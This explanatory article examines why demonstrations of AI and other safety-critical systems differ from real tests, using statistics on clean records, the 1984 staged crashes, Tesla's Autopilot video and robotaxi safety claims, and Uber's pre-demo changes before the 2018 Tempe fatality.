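# AI demonstrations and the testing of safety-critical systems

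## What a demonstration shows and what a test must show

Artificial intelligence (AI) now drives taxis, reads medical scans and operates other software for its users. Some of these uses are safety-critical, meaning that a mistake can injure or kill someone. Train brakes are safety-critical, and so is the program in a driverless car that decides whether the shape ahead is a pedestrian. Companies usually present their AI programs to the public through demonstrations, such as a filmed drive across a city or a diagnosis in front of an audience. Passengers, hospitals and regulators then have to decide whether to rely on the program in ordinary service. For that they need to know how often it fails in the conditions where people will use it, and a demonstration seldom shows this.

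Mary Cummings, then a Duke University professor who studied how people supervise autonomous machines, argued in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (2021) that a demonstration in which a system works almost as if it were in service should not replace testing. The concern was still current in 2026, when the engineering society SAE held a panel on "embodied AI", meaning AI that acts through a physical machine such as a car or a warehouse robot. *Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) reports from that panel that many such systems impress in controlled demonstrations and then struggle in live operation. The panelists wanted companies to treat readiness for deployment as a separate milestone from a successful prototype. Both papers rest on the judgement of experienced people and neither counts how many demonstrations ended in disappointment,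 so they are decent evidence that the problem is familiar, but they don't show how common it is.

### The terms, with one imaginary shuttle

Suppose a company builds a driverless shuttle to carry patients between the buildings of a large hospital.

In a demonstration, people show that a system can do something under conditions they choose. For example, a company takes the mayor around the grounds in its self-driving shuttle on a dry morning, and the shuttle stops at every crossing.

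A test is a trial that the system can fail. The testers fix the conditions beforehand and count every failure. Before starting, the company writes down that the shuttle will make 200 trips at randomly chosen hours and that any unplanned stop or human takeover counts as a failure. It then publishes all 200 results. In *Put to the Test*, the sociologists Stark and Marres define a test as an orchestrated attempt to reveal properties or capacities that may be unknown. The mayor's ride does not meet the "unknown" part of this definition, because the company already knows how the ride will end, or thinks it does, and would otherwise have postponed the visit. *Put to the Test* also cites Trevor Pinch's formula that tests are to technology as experiments are to science.

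Reliability is the rate at which a system performs correctly over many uses. If a system passes 196 of 200 test trips, its measured reliability is 98%. That figure means little unless readers also know the conditions of the trips.

Operating conditions are the places, times, weather, users and tasks for which the makers intend a system. In driving, they are called the "operational design domain". For the shuttle, they might be the hospital's own roads in daylight, below 25 kilometres an hour and without snow. Such a list is hard to complete. Cummings describes a real driverless shuttle that crashed in Las Vegas in 2017. A truck was backing up slowly, and its driver expected the shuttle behind to back up too, as a human driver would have, but the shuttle could not reverse. Very few people would have thought to include "other drivers who expect us to back up" in a list of operating conditions,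 and Li and colleagues accept that nobody can list every scenario in advance for machines that work in open surroundings.

Validation is evidence that a system does its intended job, safely enough, under the conditions in which people will use it. The shuttle could complete all 200 trips with healthy volunteers and still not be validated for its actual passengers, some of whom board with a drip stand and need time to sit down.

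Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was built or tested on and the data it receives in use. Snow causes such a shift for the shuttle that learned to follow lane markings in a dry autumn. Li and colleagues give the example of a model that learned from high-definition (1080p) simulated pictures and will fail if the camera on the actual machine delivers only 800 by 600 pixels. Cummings describes a speech program that understands a person from New York City but not the same sentence from somebody in Appalachia. She calls this weakness brittleness, the inability to cope outside a narrow set of assumptions, which is a nuisance in a telephone menu but can be fatal in a vehicle.

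### What follows from one success

A single success shows that a task is possible. If everyone believed that no machine could land an aircraft, the first automatic landing would prove them wrong. But that landing would provide little evidence of how often the machine crashes, because a machine that crashes on half its approaches can land once, just as one that crashes on one approach in a million can.

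The arithmetic is short. Let p be the probability that a system succeeds on one try, and suppose for now that the tries are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next. The system fails a single try with probability 1 − p, and it fails all of k tries with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability that it succeeds at least once is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − p)^k

The probability that it succeeds every time is

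p^k

Suppose a system succeeds on 70% of its tries. In eight independent tries, the probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.3^8, or more than 99.9%, and the probability of eight successes is 0.7^8, or a little under 6%. A film crew that records eight takes is therefore practically certain to get a good one, while a passenger who takes eight rides with the same system has about one chance in seventeen that all of them go well.

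| Success on one try | At least one success in 8 tries | Success on all 8 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83% | 0.0003% |
| 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| 70% | 99.99% | 5.8% |
| 90% | over 99.99% | 43% |
| 99% | over 99.99% | 92% |

The middle column barely changes once p passes one half, so someone who watches for a single success can hardly tell a mediocre system from an excellent one. The two differ greatly in the right-hand column, which reflects what a regular user experiences.

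The assumption of independence often fails. Suppose the hospital shuttle works on every dry day and fails on every wet day, and seven days in ten are dry. Its average success rate is still 70%, but eight rides on one day will all succeed or all fail, so the chance of at least one success and the chance of eight successes are both 70%. Repeating a ride under the same conditions therefore adds little evidence. Likewise, if a program always returns the same answer to the same input, independent evidence about it has to come from different inputs.

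### What follows from many successes

Developers often report a clean record: so many tries and no failure. Statisticians have a standard way to say what such a record rules out. Let p now stand for the probability that a try fails, and let n be the number of tries. The system gets through all n without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. If the failure rate is high, a long clean record would be a remarkable piece of luck. By the usual convention of 95% confidence, a statistician rejects every failure rate under which the clean record would have turned up less than 5% of the time. The border lies where

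(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. So n × p is about 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, after n tries without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. This approximation is accurate only after a few dozen tries. For a single try it gives an impossible 300%, so the limit has to be calculated from the exact equation, (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, where p is the failure rate. With n = 1, p is 0.95. At 95% confidence, one flawless run therefore rules out only failure rates above 95%, while ten rule out rates above about 26% and 100 rule out rates above about 3%.

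Whether 3% is good enough depends on the job. If the hospital shuttle makes 50 trips a day, a 3% failure rate means a failure on most days, and 100 perfect trips would not rule out that rate. Lowering the limit to one failure in a thousand takes about 3,000 tries without a failure, and lowering it to one in a million takes about three million. The same arithmetic applies to how many miles a driverless car must cover before its record can count as proof of safety, and to how much anyone can infer from an AI agent that has finished a task once.

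Three things can spoil the calculation. The first is dropping a failure from the record. A single failure in n tries raises the limit from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, so a company that discards one bad run in 100 as a "technical problem" reports a limit of 3% when the correct figure is nearly 5%. The second, which is less obvious, is changing the system midway. After a software update, the earlier tries count only so far as the engineers can show that the change did no harm elsewhere. The third and most serious is testing under conditions that differ from those of future use. Runs on dry mornings, however many, can't establish the failure rate on wet nights.

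A 95% confidence level means that if the system were worse than the limit, a clean record would appear less than 5% of the time. People often misread this as a 95% probability that the system is safe, but that probability would also depend on what they had reason to believe before the test.

### Five ways a display departs from use

These calculations are valid only if the trials are a fair sample of ordinary use. Trials in a demonstration usually aren't, for one or more of five reasons.

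1. The people in charge choose the conditions. Cummings notes that many companies have shown impressive self-driving in sunshine on well-marked roads, where uncertainty is low and the car needs little beyond the routine skill of keeping between the lines. Suppose a car fails on one trip in a thousand in the dry and on one in ten in the rain, and that it rains on one day in five. Its overall failure rate is about 2%, some twenty times what anyone would have measured in the sunshine.

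2. They prepare the system for those exact conditions. Engineers can map the route in fine detail, train the software on the very images it will face, or rehearse until every fault on that one course has gone. A pupil who has seen the examination paper may know the subject well or may know only the paper, and the mark will be the same. The remedy is to try the system on a route or a patient that its makers have never seen.

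3. Somebody helps out of sight. In what engineers call the Wizard of Oz technique, people pretend to be the AI, and Cummings reports that it has turned up across numerous applications. Milder forms are more ordinary, such as a remote operator who takes over at a hard junction, or an assistant who rephrases a question until the program can answer it. The measured success rate then belongs to the machine and the helper together.

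4. The audience sees only the best run. If a company films one ride and shows it whatever happens, a flawless film leaves failure rates up to 95% open. If it films eight and releases the best, the corresponding limit is about 99.4%, since a system that fails on 99.4% of its tries still has a 5% chance of one success in eight. The viewer usually doesn't know the number of takes, and without it nobody can do the sum.

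5. The measure differs from the outcome that people care about. Panelists with a background in machine learning told the SAE session that scores for a model alone are a poor guide to readiness, according to Li and colleagues, because a model can score well and then fail with a dirty sensor or an unexpected user. In medicine the distance can be greater still. A program may label nearly every scan correctly while no patient lives any longer, perhaps because the doctors would have caught the same tumours without it.

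These problems can arise without bad faith. A company may pick a sunny day because rain spoils the film. A proper test can also have them. Preparation or a poor choice of measure can distort the results of an exam even when the questions are fixed and every wrong answer is counted.

### Two crashes in 1984

In his 1988 paper "Public Experiments and Displays of Virtuosity", the sociologist Harry Collins separated experiments from demonstrations. Collins and Pinch (2002) returned to the subject in *Crash!*, which discusses two crashes that engineers staged in 1984, one with a train and one with an airliner.

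In Britain, the Central Electricity Generating Board moved spent nuclear fuel by rail in strong containers called flasks, and much of the public disliked this. So on 17 July 1984 the board crashed a train into a flask on live television. The train weighed 239 tons and was travelling at 100 miles an hour, according to the National Railway Museum's *Operation Smash Hit*. The flask weighed 50 tons, and engineers had pressurised it to 100 pounds per square inch so that they could detect a leak. It lost 0.29 pounds of pressure according to ANS Nuclear Cafe's *A look back at 1984 U.K. spent fuel flask test* (2020), or 0.26 according to Discover. On either figure, the flask held. Sir Walter Marshall, the board's chairman, told the cameras immediately afterwards that if this did not convince people, nothing would.

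*Testing powers of engagement* (Marres, 2009) reports that Collins asked whether the crash had met the norms by which scientists produce knowledge, and concluded that it had not. There are clear grounds for that answer. The crash belonged to a series in which engineers also dropped and crushed flasks, and the board would probably not have invited live television if it had much doubt about the result. Viewers saw one flask survive one collision, so they could conclude that a flask of this kind can survive a very violent impact. They could not conclude much about a flask with a badly fitted lid, or one that lies in a fire for hours, but Marshall's remark encouraged them to treat those questions as settled too.

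The airliner crashed on 1 December at Edwards Air Force Base in California. NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wanted to find out whether anti-misting kerosene, a jet fuel with a fire-suppressing additive, would hold back the flames long enough for people to escape a crashed aircraft. The planners spent four years on the test and specified the conditions in detail. Air Facts' *Intentionally crashing a Boeing* (2016) gives the account of a witness who attended for the airline Pan Am. A remotely controlled Boeing 720 carrying 76,000 pounds of the fuel was to slide, wings level, into eight fixed barriers, which would cut open the fuel tanks but leave the cabin intact. NASA had invited airlines and manufacturers to watch.

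The impact did not go as planned. The official caption to DVIDS's *CID Aircraft slap-down*, a photograph of the first moments of impact, describes the left wing digging into the lakebed as the aircraft slid towards the barriers. The aircraft then burned. Air Facts calls the demonstration a "bold but ill-conceived experiment that went up in smoke".

The crash proved that the fuel could fail to prevent a large fire, but not how often it would, just as one success proves only that success is possible. A study for the FAA that compared full-scale crashes with large spill trials and small laboratory rigs found ample evidence that certain anti-misting fuels could eliminate large fireballs in survivable crashes. Someone who believed that study could say that the aircraft had hit the ground in the wrong attitude. Someone who doubted the fuel could reply that real accidents don't happen wings level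 either, and that a fuel which works only in a wings-level crash is of little use. One run could not show which explanation was right. Several runs at different angles might have, though each would have destroyed another airliner. The crash also produced other data, from instrumented dummies in the cabin and cameras that recorded how the fire spread.

The airliner crash was officially called the Controlled Impact Demonstration, but it was more like a test than the train crash was, because it could go wrong in front of the guests, and it did. Labels are a poor guide to whether an event is a test or a demonstration. *Making a show of it*, a study of displays of government innovation, treats experiments, demonstrations, displays of virtuosity and plain entertainment as related, with boundaries that are sometimes blurred and disputed.

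### What demonstrations are good for

A successful demonstration shows that something is possible and helps investors and researchers see where further work might be worthwhile. A failed one can be even more useful to the builders if they investigate the failure. Demonstrations also let buyers watch a product work, which is the purpose of a corporate "tech demo". That may be all buyers need if the product cannot hurt anyone, as with a photo editor that fails one time in ten, because the user can try again.

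Demonstrations also reach people whom a technical report will not. Marres cites the sociologist Andrew Barry's view that public experiments draw people in because they appeal to the senses. According to Marshall, the British public had refused to take the experts' word about the flasks and had asked to see them tested, which seems a fair request. The flask tests cost about £4 million in total. A museum curator told Discover that the board thought the money well spent, both as proof of safety and as a way to quieten protest. Opponents of nuclear power continued to protest.

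A harsh demonstration deserves more weight than a gentle one. If a flask survives being hit by a train at a hundred miles an hour, an engineer who understands how metal bends and tears can argue that it will also survive the same blow at forty. The train crash was therefore better evidence than a single test would usually be. Software that has learned from examples offers much less of this kind of support, because a scene that is easy for a person may be hard for the program. Cummings cites researchers who got a vision program to read a stop sign as a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit by putting four small black and white stickers on it, and others who changed a program's answer by altering one pixel of the picture. Those results date from 2017 and 2019, and newer programs may well resist these particular tricks. But an engineer who has watched a car get through a hard junction still has to test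 it on simpler ones.

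## Tesla: from the 2016 self-driving video to the Austin robotaxis

In October 2016 Tesla released a video, nearly four minutes long, in which a Model X drives itself from a house in Menlo Park, California, to the company's then headquarters in Palo Alto. Carpenter (2023), in *Did Tesla's Autopilot claims cross the line?*, describes a flawless trip along side streets, a highway and a parking lot, with a man in the driver's seat who never takes the wheel. The caption begins "The person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons" and adds that he is doing nothing and the car is driving itself. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, promoted the video on Twitter, writing "Tesla drives itself (no human input at all)".

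In July 2022, Ashok Elluswamy testified about how Tesla had made the 2016 video. He was then director of software for Autopilot, the Tesla system that helps with steering and braking while the driver supervises. His deposition was part of a lawsuit over the death of Walter Huang, an Apple engineer whose Tesla crashed in 2018. KSL's *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies* carries the Reuters account of the transcript. Musk had asked for a demonstration, and the Autopilot team chose the route and used a 3D map of it. Drivers had to take control during test runs. When the team tried to show the car parking itself with nobody at the wheel, a test car hit a fence in Tesla's parking lot. The car in the video stopped at a red light and pulled away on green, which the system Tesla was selling could not do. A lawyer asked Elluswamy whether the video showed how a production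 car performed at the time, and he answered, "It does not."

Elluswamy said the film was meant "to portray what was possible to build into the system", not what customers could have in 2016. That is a legitimate use of a demonstration. But the caption and Musk's post were in the present tense and described a car that drove itself, and according to Carpenter neither Tesla nor Musk mentioned the takeovers or the fence. Andrew McDevitt, the lawyer for Huang's widow, called it "obviously misleading" to show the film without a disclaimer. He was arguing for his client, but it is hard to see what in the film would have corrected a viewer's impression.

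### The studio lot and the streets of Austin

In May 2026, Reuters published an investigation into how Tesla prepared its later demonstrations (reprinted in Carrier Management, 2026). The reporters interviewed a former self-driving engineer and nine former "data labelers", who marked up video from Tesla cars so that engineers could use it to train Full Self-Driving (FSD), the more ambitious successor to Autopilot.

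In October 2024 Musk showed an invited crowd about 20 prototypes of the Cybercab, a two-seat taxi without a steering wheel or pedals. The cars moved slowly around the Warner Bros. studio lot near Los Angeles with nobody driving. Two former labelers told Reuters that for weeks beforehand, staff had driven the prototypes every night from six in the evening until dawn, filming the route the cars would follow. Labelers then spent hundreds of hours marking kerbs and road lines on that footage to prevent anything embarrassing at the event.

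Tesla spent months preparing for the robotaxi service it opened in Austin, Texas, in June 2025. It filmed the stop lights, road signs and other features of a limited zone, and labelers annotated the video so that the software could handle picking up passengers and making way for emergency vehicles. Three former employees said the labeling staff in Utah doubled to about 300 in the six months before the launch and worked mainly on making the launch go smoothly. Two of them said each software update during this period improved some driving behaviours and worsened others. The Utah office displayed the number of miles between driver interventions on two large screens, and one former employee said the figure went "up and down like the stock market".

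Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, also maps every city before it starts there, so filming the streets in advance is not deceptive in itself. But Musk had dismissed Waymo's method as "quite fragile", and in January 2025 he told investors that Tesla had a "generalized AI solution" that needed no high-precision local maps. One labeler said the cars could not "get creative outside of" the streets Tesla had prepared. If the labelers are right, a smooth ride in Austin was evidence of how the cars drive on those streets, and much weaker evidence of how they would drive in a city Tesla had not filmed.

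Reuters relied on the labelers' memories and did not see the footage they described of FSD's failures, which included cars hitting animals without braking and near misses with children. Tesla did not respond to detailed questions. Former staff may also have grievances, and labelers see the clips that managers assign to them, often because something went wrong, so, like the audience at the studio lot, they can't tell how often FSD fails. But several of them agreed on the main points, and anonymous sources have been right about Tesla before. In 2021 the *New York Times* reported from such sources that Tesla had mapped the route of the 2016 video and crashed a car while making it, and Elluswamy's testimony confirmed this.

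Four of the sources thought that expanding safely could take years, a forecast that is harder to judge. Musk had predicted in July 2025 that the service would reach half the US population by the end of that year, but in May 2026 Austin had about 50 Tesla robotaxis. After that the fleet grew much faster.

### "10 times safer"

Tesla also offered a statistic as evidence. In July 2025, after the Austin launch, its finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, said that a car on FSD was ten times safer, and the chair of the board repeated the claim to shareholders in November. The claim concerned owners' cars with a driver at the wheel, not the robotaxis. The reprint in Carrier Management criticizes the figure in detail, drawing on 11 traffic-safety researchers, ten of whom considered Tesla's statistics misleading marketing.

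The biggest fault is that Tesla counted crashes inconsistently. For its own cars it counted only crashes in which an airbag went off. For other cars it used federal figures on crashes in which a vehicle was towed, many of which are too mild to set off an airbag. This raised the crash count for other cars. The federal data also record which crashes involved airbags, so Marco Benedetti, a University of Michigan researcher and former statistician at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety regulator, redid the comparison using airbag crashes for both groups. He found that Teslas using driver assistance travelled about three times as far between crashes as other cars, not ten times.

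On its website, Tesla defends its choice of the tow-away sample by arguing that, of the government's data sets, it comes closest to Tesla's own count of major collisions. The broader sample of police reports, Tesla says, consists mostly of crashes that only damaged property. Tesla adds that it kept data filtering to a minimum. That explains the choice of data set, but it is a weak reason for skipping a filter that changes the result by a factor of three.

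Benedetti did not conclude that FSD is three times safer, because other differences remain. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old, while the average American vehicle is 12.8. Newer cars of nearly every make have automatic emergency braking and blind-spot warnings, and they crash less whether a person or software is driving. Phil Koopman, who works on autonomous-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, compared Tesla's claim to boasting that a jet airplane is faster than a World War II bomber.

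Tesla counts a crash against FSD if the system was on or had turned off within the previous five seconds, while the federal reporting rule covers crashes up to 30 seconds after a driver-assistance system turns off. If the software drifted towards a barrier and the driver grabbed the wheel, then spun into another lane seven seconds later, the crash would fall outside Tesla's window but inside the federal one. Neither window is simply correct, because the longer one also includes crashes that the driver caused unaided, but Tesla has the data to publish both counts.

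The hardest problem in comparing crash rates with and without FSD is that drivers choose when to use it. A hypothetical driver has one crash per million miles on highways and four per million in town, whether or not FSD is on. If 90% of the miles with FSD are on highways, the rate with FSD is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 crashes per million miles. If only 30% of the miles without it are on highways, the rate without it is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 4 = 3.1. FSD then looks more than twice as safe as the driver, even though it makes no difference. Tesla publishes separate figures for highways and other roads, which removes this part of the distortion. The rest remains because a driver may use FSD on a quiet avenue and switch it off outside a school at pickup time, and both count as town driving.

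Tesla considers its strongest evidence to be the comparison between Teslas using the system and Teslas that people drive themselves. Manually driven Teslas are a better baseline than the national average because they account for the age of the cars and record crashes with the same sensors. The comparison still doesn't account for drivers choosing when to switch the system on. It also measures the software together with an attentive owner, so it doesn't show how the software would perform alone, as it must in a taxi with nobody at the wheel.

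In November 2025 Tesla stopped including Autopilot, which drivers use mainly on highways, in the FSD figure, and the claim fell to seven times safer. If the airbag mismatch inflates that figure by the same factor of three, FSD is a little over two times safer, before adjusting for age or choice of road. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, the critical newsletter writer Motorhead (2026) reports that the claim had risen to nine by late 2026, and that airbag crashes with Tesla's driver assistance on had risen faster than the miles driven. Over a year the share of FSD miles driven off the highway also rose from 36% to 42%, and some worsening is to be expected as drivers use the system on harder streets. FSD may well prevent crashes, but the published figures can't show how many.

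### What 380,000 clean miles can show

The robotaxis have no owner who can switch the system off, so their safety record should be easier to interpret. In July 2026 Elluswamy, by then Tesla's vice president for AI software, told investors, "Zero notable incidents over 380,000 miles." Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* reports that he took this as proof that a car can drive safely with cameras alone, without the laser sensors Waymo uses. Passengers had by then paid for 2.5 million miles, according to The Standard's *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts*, including the 380,000 without a safety monitor in the car.

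Human drivers provide the yardstick. Waymo has used a benchmark of 3.25 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers in Austin. Over 380,000 miles, people driving at that rate would expect 3.25 × 0.38, or about 1.2 injury crashes. The chance that they would have none at all is

(1 − 0.00000325)^380,000 ≈ e^(−1.235) ≈ 0.29

Ordinary drivers would have gone the same 380,000 miles without an injury crash about 29% of the time. By the rule of three, the robotaxis' clean record rules out only rates above roughly 7.9 injury crashes per million miles, more than twice the human benchmark. The record therefore cannot show whether Tesla's robotaxis were far safer than human drivers or twice as dangerous.

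The calculation also assumes, in Tesla's favor, that a "notable incident", a term Tesla did not define, means a crash with an injury. Elluswamy said that any reported incidents involved other road users hitting a stationary robotaxi, but earlier crash reports from the service included two cars that had backed into fixed objects at one or two miles an hour. It is unclear whether Tesla would count such collisions as notable, and a company that decides which failures count only after they happen can keep its total at zero for a long time.

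### A better car in fair weather

That same July, AMCI Testing (2026), a firm outside Tesla that has compared cars since 1984, called FSD's cameras-only system dramatically improved, with strong lane positioning and control of the vehicle. It had driven more than 1,000 miles with FSD in good weather but had not yet tested it in rain and fog. The firm also found repeated navigation errors that it thought unacceptable in a robotaxi. Its director, Guy Mangiamele, warned that the improvement would lead drivers to watch the car less closely while it was still making mistakes.

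A thousand miles of driving is enough to show whether a car takes wrong turns, but it shows almost nothing about the rate of injury crashes, which human drivers have about once in 300,000 miles. AMCI's praise and the former labelers' worries can therefore both be correct.

Tesla removed people from its taxis in stages. Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025) describes a launch fleet of about a dozen Model Ys with a human observer in the front seat, and Reuters adds that other monitors could take over remotely. In January 2026 Tesla began to offer a few rides in Austin with no monitor on board, although the Miami Herald notes that people filmed some of these taxis being followed by a second car carrying a monitor. In September Musk put dozens of Cybercabs, which have no controls for passengers, on Austin's streets. The Texas Tribune then put the driverless Tesla fleet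 at just over 200 cars in six cities, against more than 4,000 for Waymo in 14. By early December, Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* cited a crowd-sourced count of more than 1,300.

### Three million miles and no injuries

In October 2026 Tesla published a Robotaxi Safety Report that was much more informative than Elluswamy's sentence. Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026) reports that between 22 January and 18 October the cars drove 3.1 million miles with no safety employee on board, injured nobody, set off no airbags and hit no pedestrians or cyclists. Tesla also estimated how many such crashes human drivers would have caused over the same distance, so readers can calculate how surprising each zero is.

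| Record | Crashes expected from human drivers | Chance of none at the human rate |
|---|---|---|
| 380,000 miles, no injury crash | 1.2 | 29% |
| 3.1 million miles, no injury crash | 9.1 | 0.01% |
| 3.1 million miles, no airbag crash | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| 3.1 million miles, no pedestrian or cyclist hit | 0.52 | 59% |

Luck is a poor explanation for the absence of injuries over 3.1 million miles. The absence of injuries to pedestrians and cyclists, probably the result people in Austin care about most, is very weak evidence of safety so far, because human drivers would more often than not also injure no pedestrians or cyclists over that distance.

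Tesla's injury count includes only collisions in which the robotaxi made the first contact. Tesla describes one case that it left out, in which another vehicle hit an SUV and pushed it into a robotaxi waiting at a stop sign, and someone in a vehicle other than the robotaxi went to hospital. Tesla's estimate for human drivers works out at 2.9 injury crashes per million miles. This figure probably includes crashes that the other party began, because it is close to the Austin benchmark of 3.25 that Waymo uses in a comparison regardless of fault. Tesla's record still looks better than human driving if either problem is corrected. If only half of the 9.1 injury crashes expected of human drivers would count under Tesla's rule, the chance that they would have had none rises to about 1%. If the excluded case is counted instead, the chance that human drivers would have had one injury crash or none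 is about 0.1%.

The podcast episode *Limitations of Robotaxi Safety Claims with Phil Koopman* (2026) lists other doubts, harder to quantify, that apply to all robotaxi companies. A car driving empty to its next customer has no passenger to injure, the software changes while the miles are being counted, and remote staff sometimes help. Tesla includes crashes in which a remote operator was assisting or in control, so its figure describes the car and operator together. Its miles are also unevenly spread, with two-thirds in Austin, only 46,000 in Miami, and only 113,000 in the rain. Human drivers would cover 113,000 miles without an injury crash about 72% of the time at the rate Tesla estimates for them. There is therefore still little evidence about safety in wet weather, which AMCI considered the open question.

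Tesla released these figures with a set of clips in which robotaxis brake for a pedestrian, loose pets and the cars of two competitors, Waymo and Avride. Infobae's *En video* (2026) reports that Elluswamy shared them as "Robotaxi B-roll", a film-making term for supplementary footage. Like the 2016 video, the clips show selected successes, but this time viewers could also look up a count of miles and crashes.

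On 2 December Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari could not establish whether this included rides with a monitor on board or testing before the service opened. Tesla's counter showed 3.6 million driverless miles on 25 October, so if all 10 million were driverless, the fleet drove 6.4 million of them in 38 days. A fast-growing fleet might conceivably do that, but the figure is not reliable enough for calculations like the ones above until Tesla explains what it counted.

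### The crash file

Companies must report certain crashes involving automated driving to NHTSA, and these reports are the main check on Tesla's own account. In February 2026 Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) counted the first 14. On 18 February, Fortune (2026) reported an estimate by the electric-car news site Electrek that this came to one crash every 57,000 miles, nearly four times as often as Tesla says human drivers crash. The estimate deserves the same suspicion as Tesla's "10 times" figure. The 14 included a car that was hit while stationary and another that touched a pole or tree at one mile an hour. Few human drivers report a bump like that, so this comparison made Tesla look worse.

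Outsiders had trouble learning more than the number of crashes. Eight days later, another article in Fortune (2026) explained that Tesla could withhold the description of each crash as confidential business information. By November the file contained 43 robotaxi reports, up from 22 in July. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026) found that the median speed just before the crash was one mile an hour and that none had happened on a highway. The highest speed was 29 miles an hour, according to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight US crashes in two months* (2026). Four of the 43 reports involved Cybercabs in Austin. Other vehicles had hit two of these Cybercabs while they were stopped. A third had driven into a deep, water-filled pothole, and the fourth, carrying a passenger, had crossed a sidewalk and dropped off a kerb. Nobody was hurt.

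Four more Cybercab crashes are in a separate file because those cars were prototypes with steering wheels and test drivers. In one, a Cybercab hit a passenger car at 53 miles an hour on a highway in Philadelphia, and two others ended in minor injuries. Tesla withheld the descriptions of all four crashes, so the public can't tell whether the software, the test driver or somebody else was at fault. The 3.1 million miles exclude these cars, which is reasonable for a report on driverless taxis, but it means that the zeros come from slow streets and don't cover the highway driving.

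### Regulators, courts and the fine print

NHTSA has mostly acted in response to crashes. It opened an investigation in 2021 after Teslas on Autopilot struck a series of emergency vehicles. That investigation led in 2023 to a recall and a software update meant to keep drivers attentive. In 2026 the agency was examining FSD crashes in fog and sun glare, one of which killed a pedestrian, and dozens of cases in which the software ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road. It was also asking why Tesla had reported crashes late. According to the Associated Press' *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (2026), NHTSA opened a special investigation in June after a Tesla using an automated driving feature crashed into a Texas house and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. Its robotaxi inquiries covered reports of speeding near schools, none of which involved a collision or injury, according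 to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026), and how Tesla had certified a car without manual controls.

It is not easy to say which agency is responsible for policing the accuracy of Tesla's advertising. When Reuters asked NHTSA about Tesla's safety statistics, the agency pointed to the Federal Trade Commission, which declined to comment and had brought no enforcement action against Tesla by May 2026. The US Department of Justice opened a criminal investigation in 2021 into claims that the cars could drive themselves. California's motor-vehicle department also examined whether the advertising was false. According to *Tesla's FSD Logs 8.2B Miles with 7x Fewer Collisions*, an article on the investor site Rallies, Tesla stopped marketing Autopilot in California to avoid a suspension.

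In court, Tesla has often defended itself by citing its warnings to drivers. Its website tells FSD users that the features "require active driver supervision and do not make the vehicle autonomous", and it had also warned Autopilot drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. These warnings are accurate, and a driver who follows them is much safer than one who believes the 2016 caption. But Musk undercut them in November 2025, when he told shareholders that Tesla would let people "text and drive, essentially" within a month or two. Six months later, Tesla had still not done so.

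At least one jury has weighed Tesla's warnings against the product. In 2025 it returned a $243 million verdict against the company over a Florida crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot killed a 22-year-old woman and severely injured her boyfriend. The verdict did not settle whether the "10 times safer" figure or the 2016 film was lawful advertising. Tesla has appealed, and it has settled several similar cases without disclosing the terms.

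## Uber: preparing a smooth ride before the fatal crash in Tempe

Tesla filmed and labelled its routes in advance, which made its cars look better than they might have elsewhere. At Uber, some employees came to believe that preparing for a demonstration had made the cars more dangerous.

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, with one operator behind the wheel. It struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car. Two detailed accounts exist. Business Insider spoke in 2018 to seven current and former employees of Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, and saw internal emails and meeting notes. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, had the car's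 data and published *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB is the better source on what the car did, but only Business Insider looked closely at why people at Uber had set it up that way.

### One "bad experience" per ride

Uber had been counting "bad experiences", such as hard stops and jerky driving, since at least early 2017. Fleet Management Weekly, summarising figures leaked to the technology site Recode, reported that Uber's cars averaged 4.5 miles between bad experiences in mid-January of that year but only 2 miles by early March.

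Dara Khosrowshahi became Uber's chief executive later in 2017 and considered closing the self-driving unit, according to a *New York Times* report quoted by Boing Boing (2018). The unit's leaders wanted to show him progress. They planned to take him on a ride around April 2018, which staff called "Dara's ride", and to hold a large public demonstration at the end of the year. Their jobs were at stake, and Business Insider's sources said directors earned around a million dollars a year.

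In November 2017 a member of the product team sent engineers a document asking them to think about "rider-experience metrics". It allowed one bad experience per ride in the year-end demonstration. The loop on which Herzberg later died was 11.2 miles long, so a passenger could have expected five or six bad experiences per ride at the March 2017 rate. The cars may have improved by November, but one developer still called the target "an awfully high bar to meet".

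Two days later, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake hard or swerve sharply on its own in an emergency. They wrote that if the car made a violent manoeuvre and neither its operator nor nearby drivers reacted in time, it could cause a crash, so they thought it "better to suppress plans with emergency actions in online operation". A few weeks later they restored some of the swerving but not the hard braking.

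### Why a worse car can give a better ride

Driving software can miss a real obstacle or brake when it doesn't need to. Engineers can reduce unnecessary braking by making the car respond less readily, but the car will then also respond to fewer real dangers unless the software gets better at telling them from false alarms.

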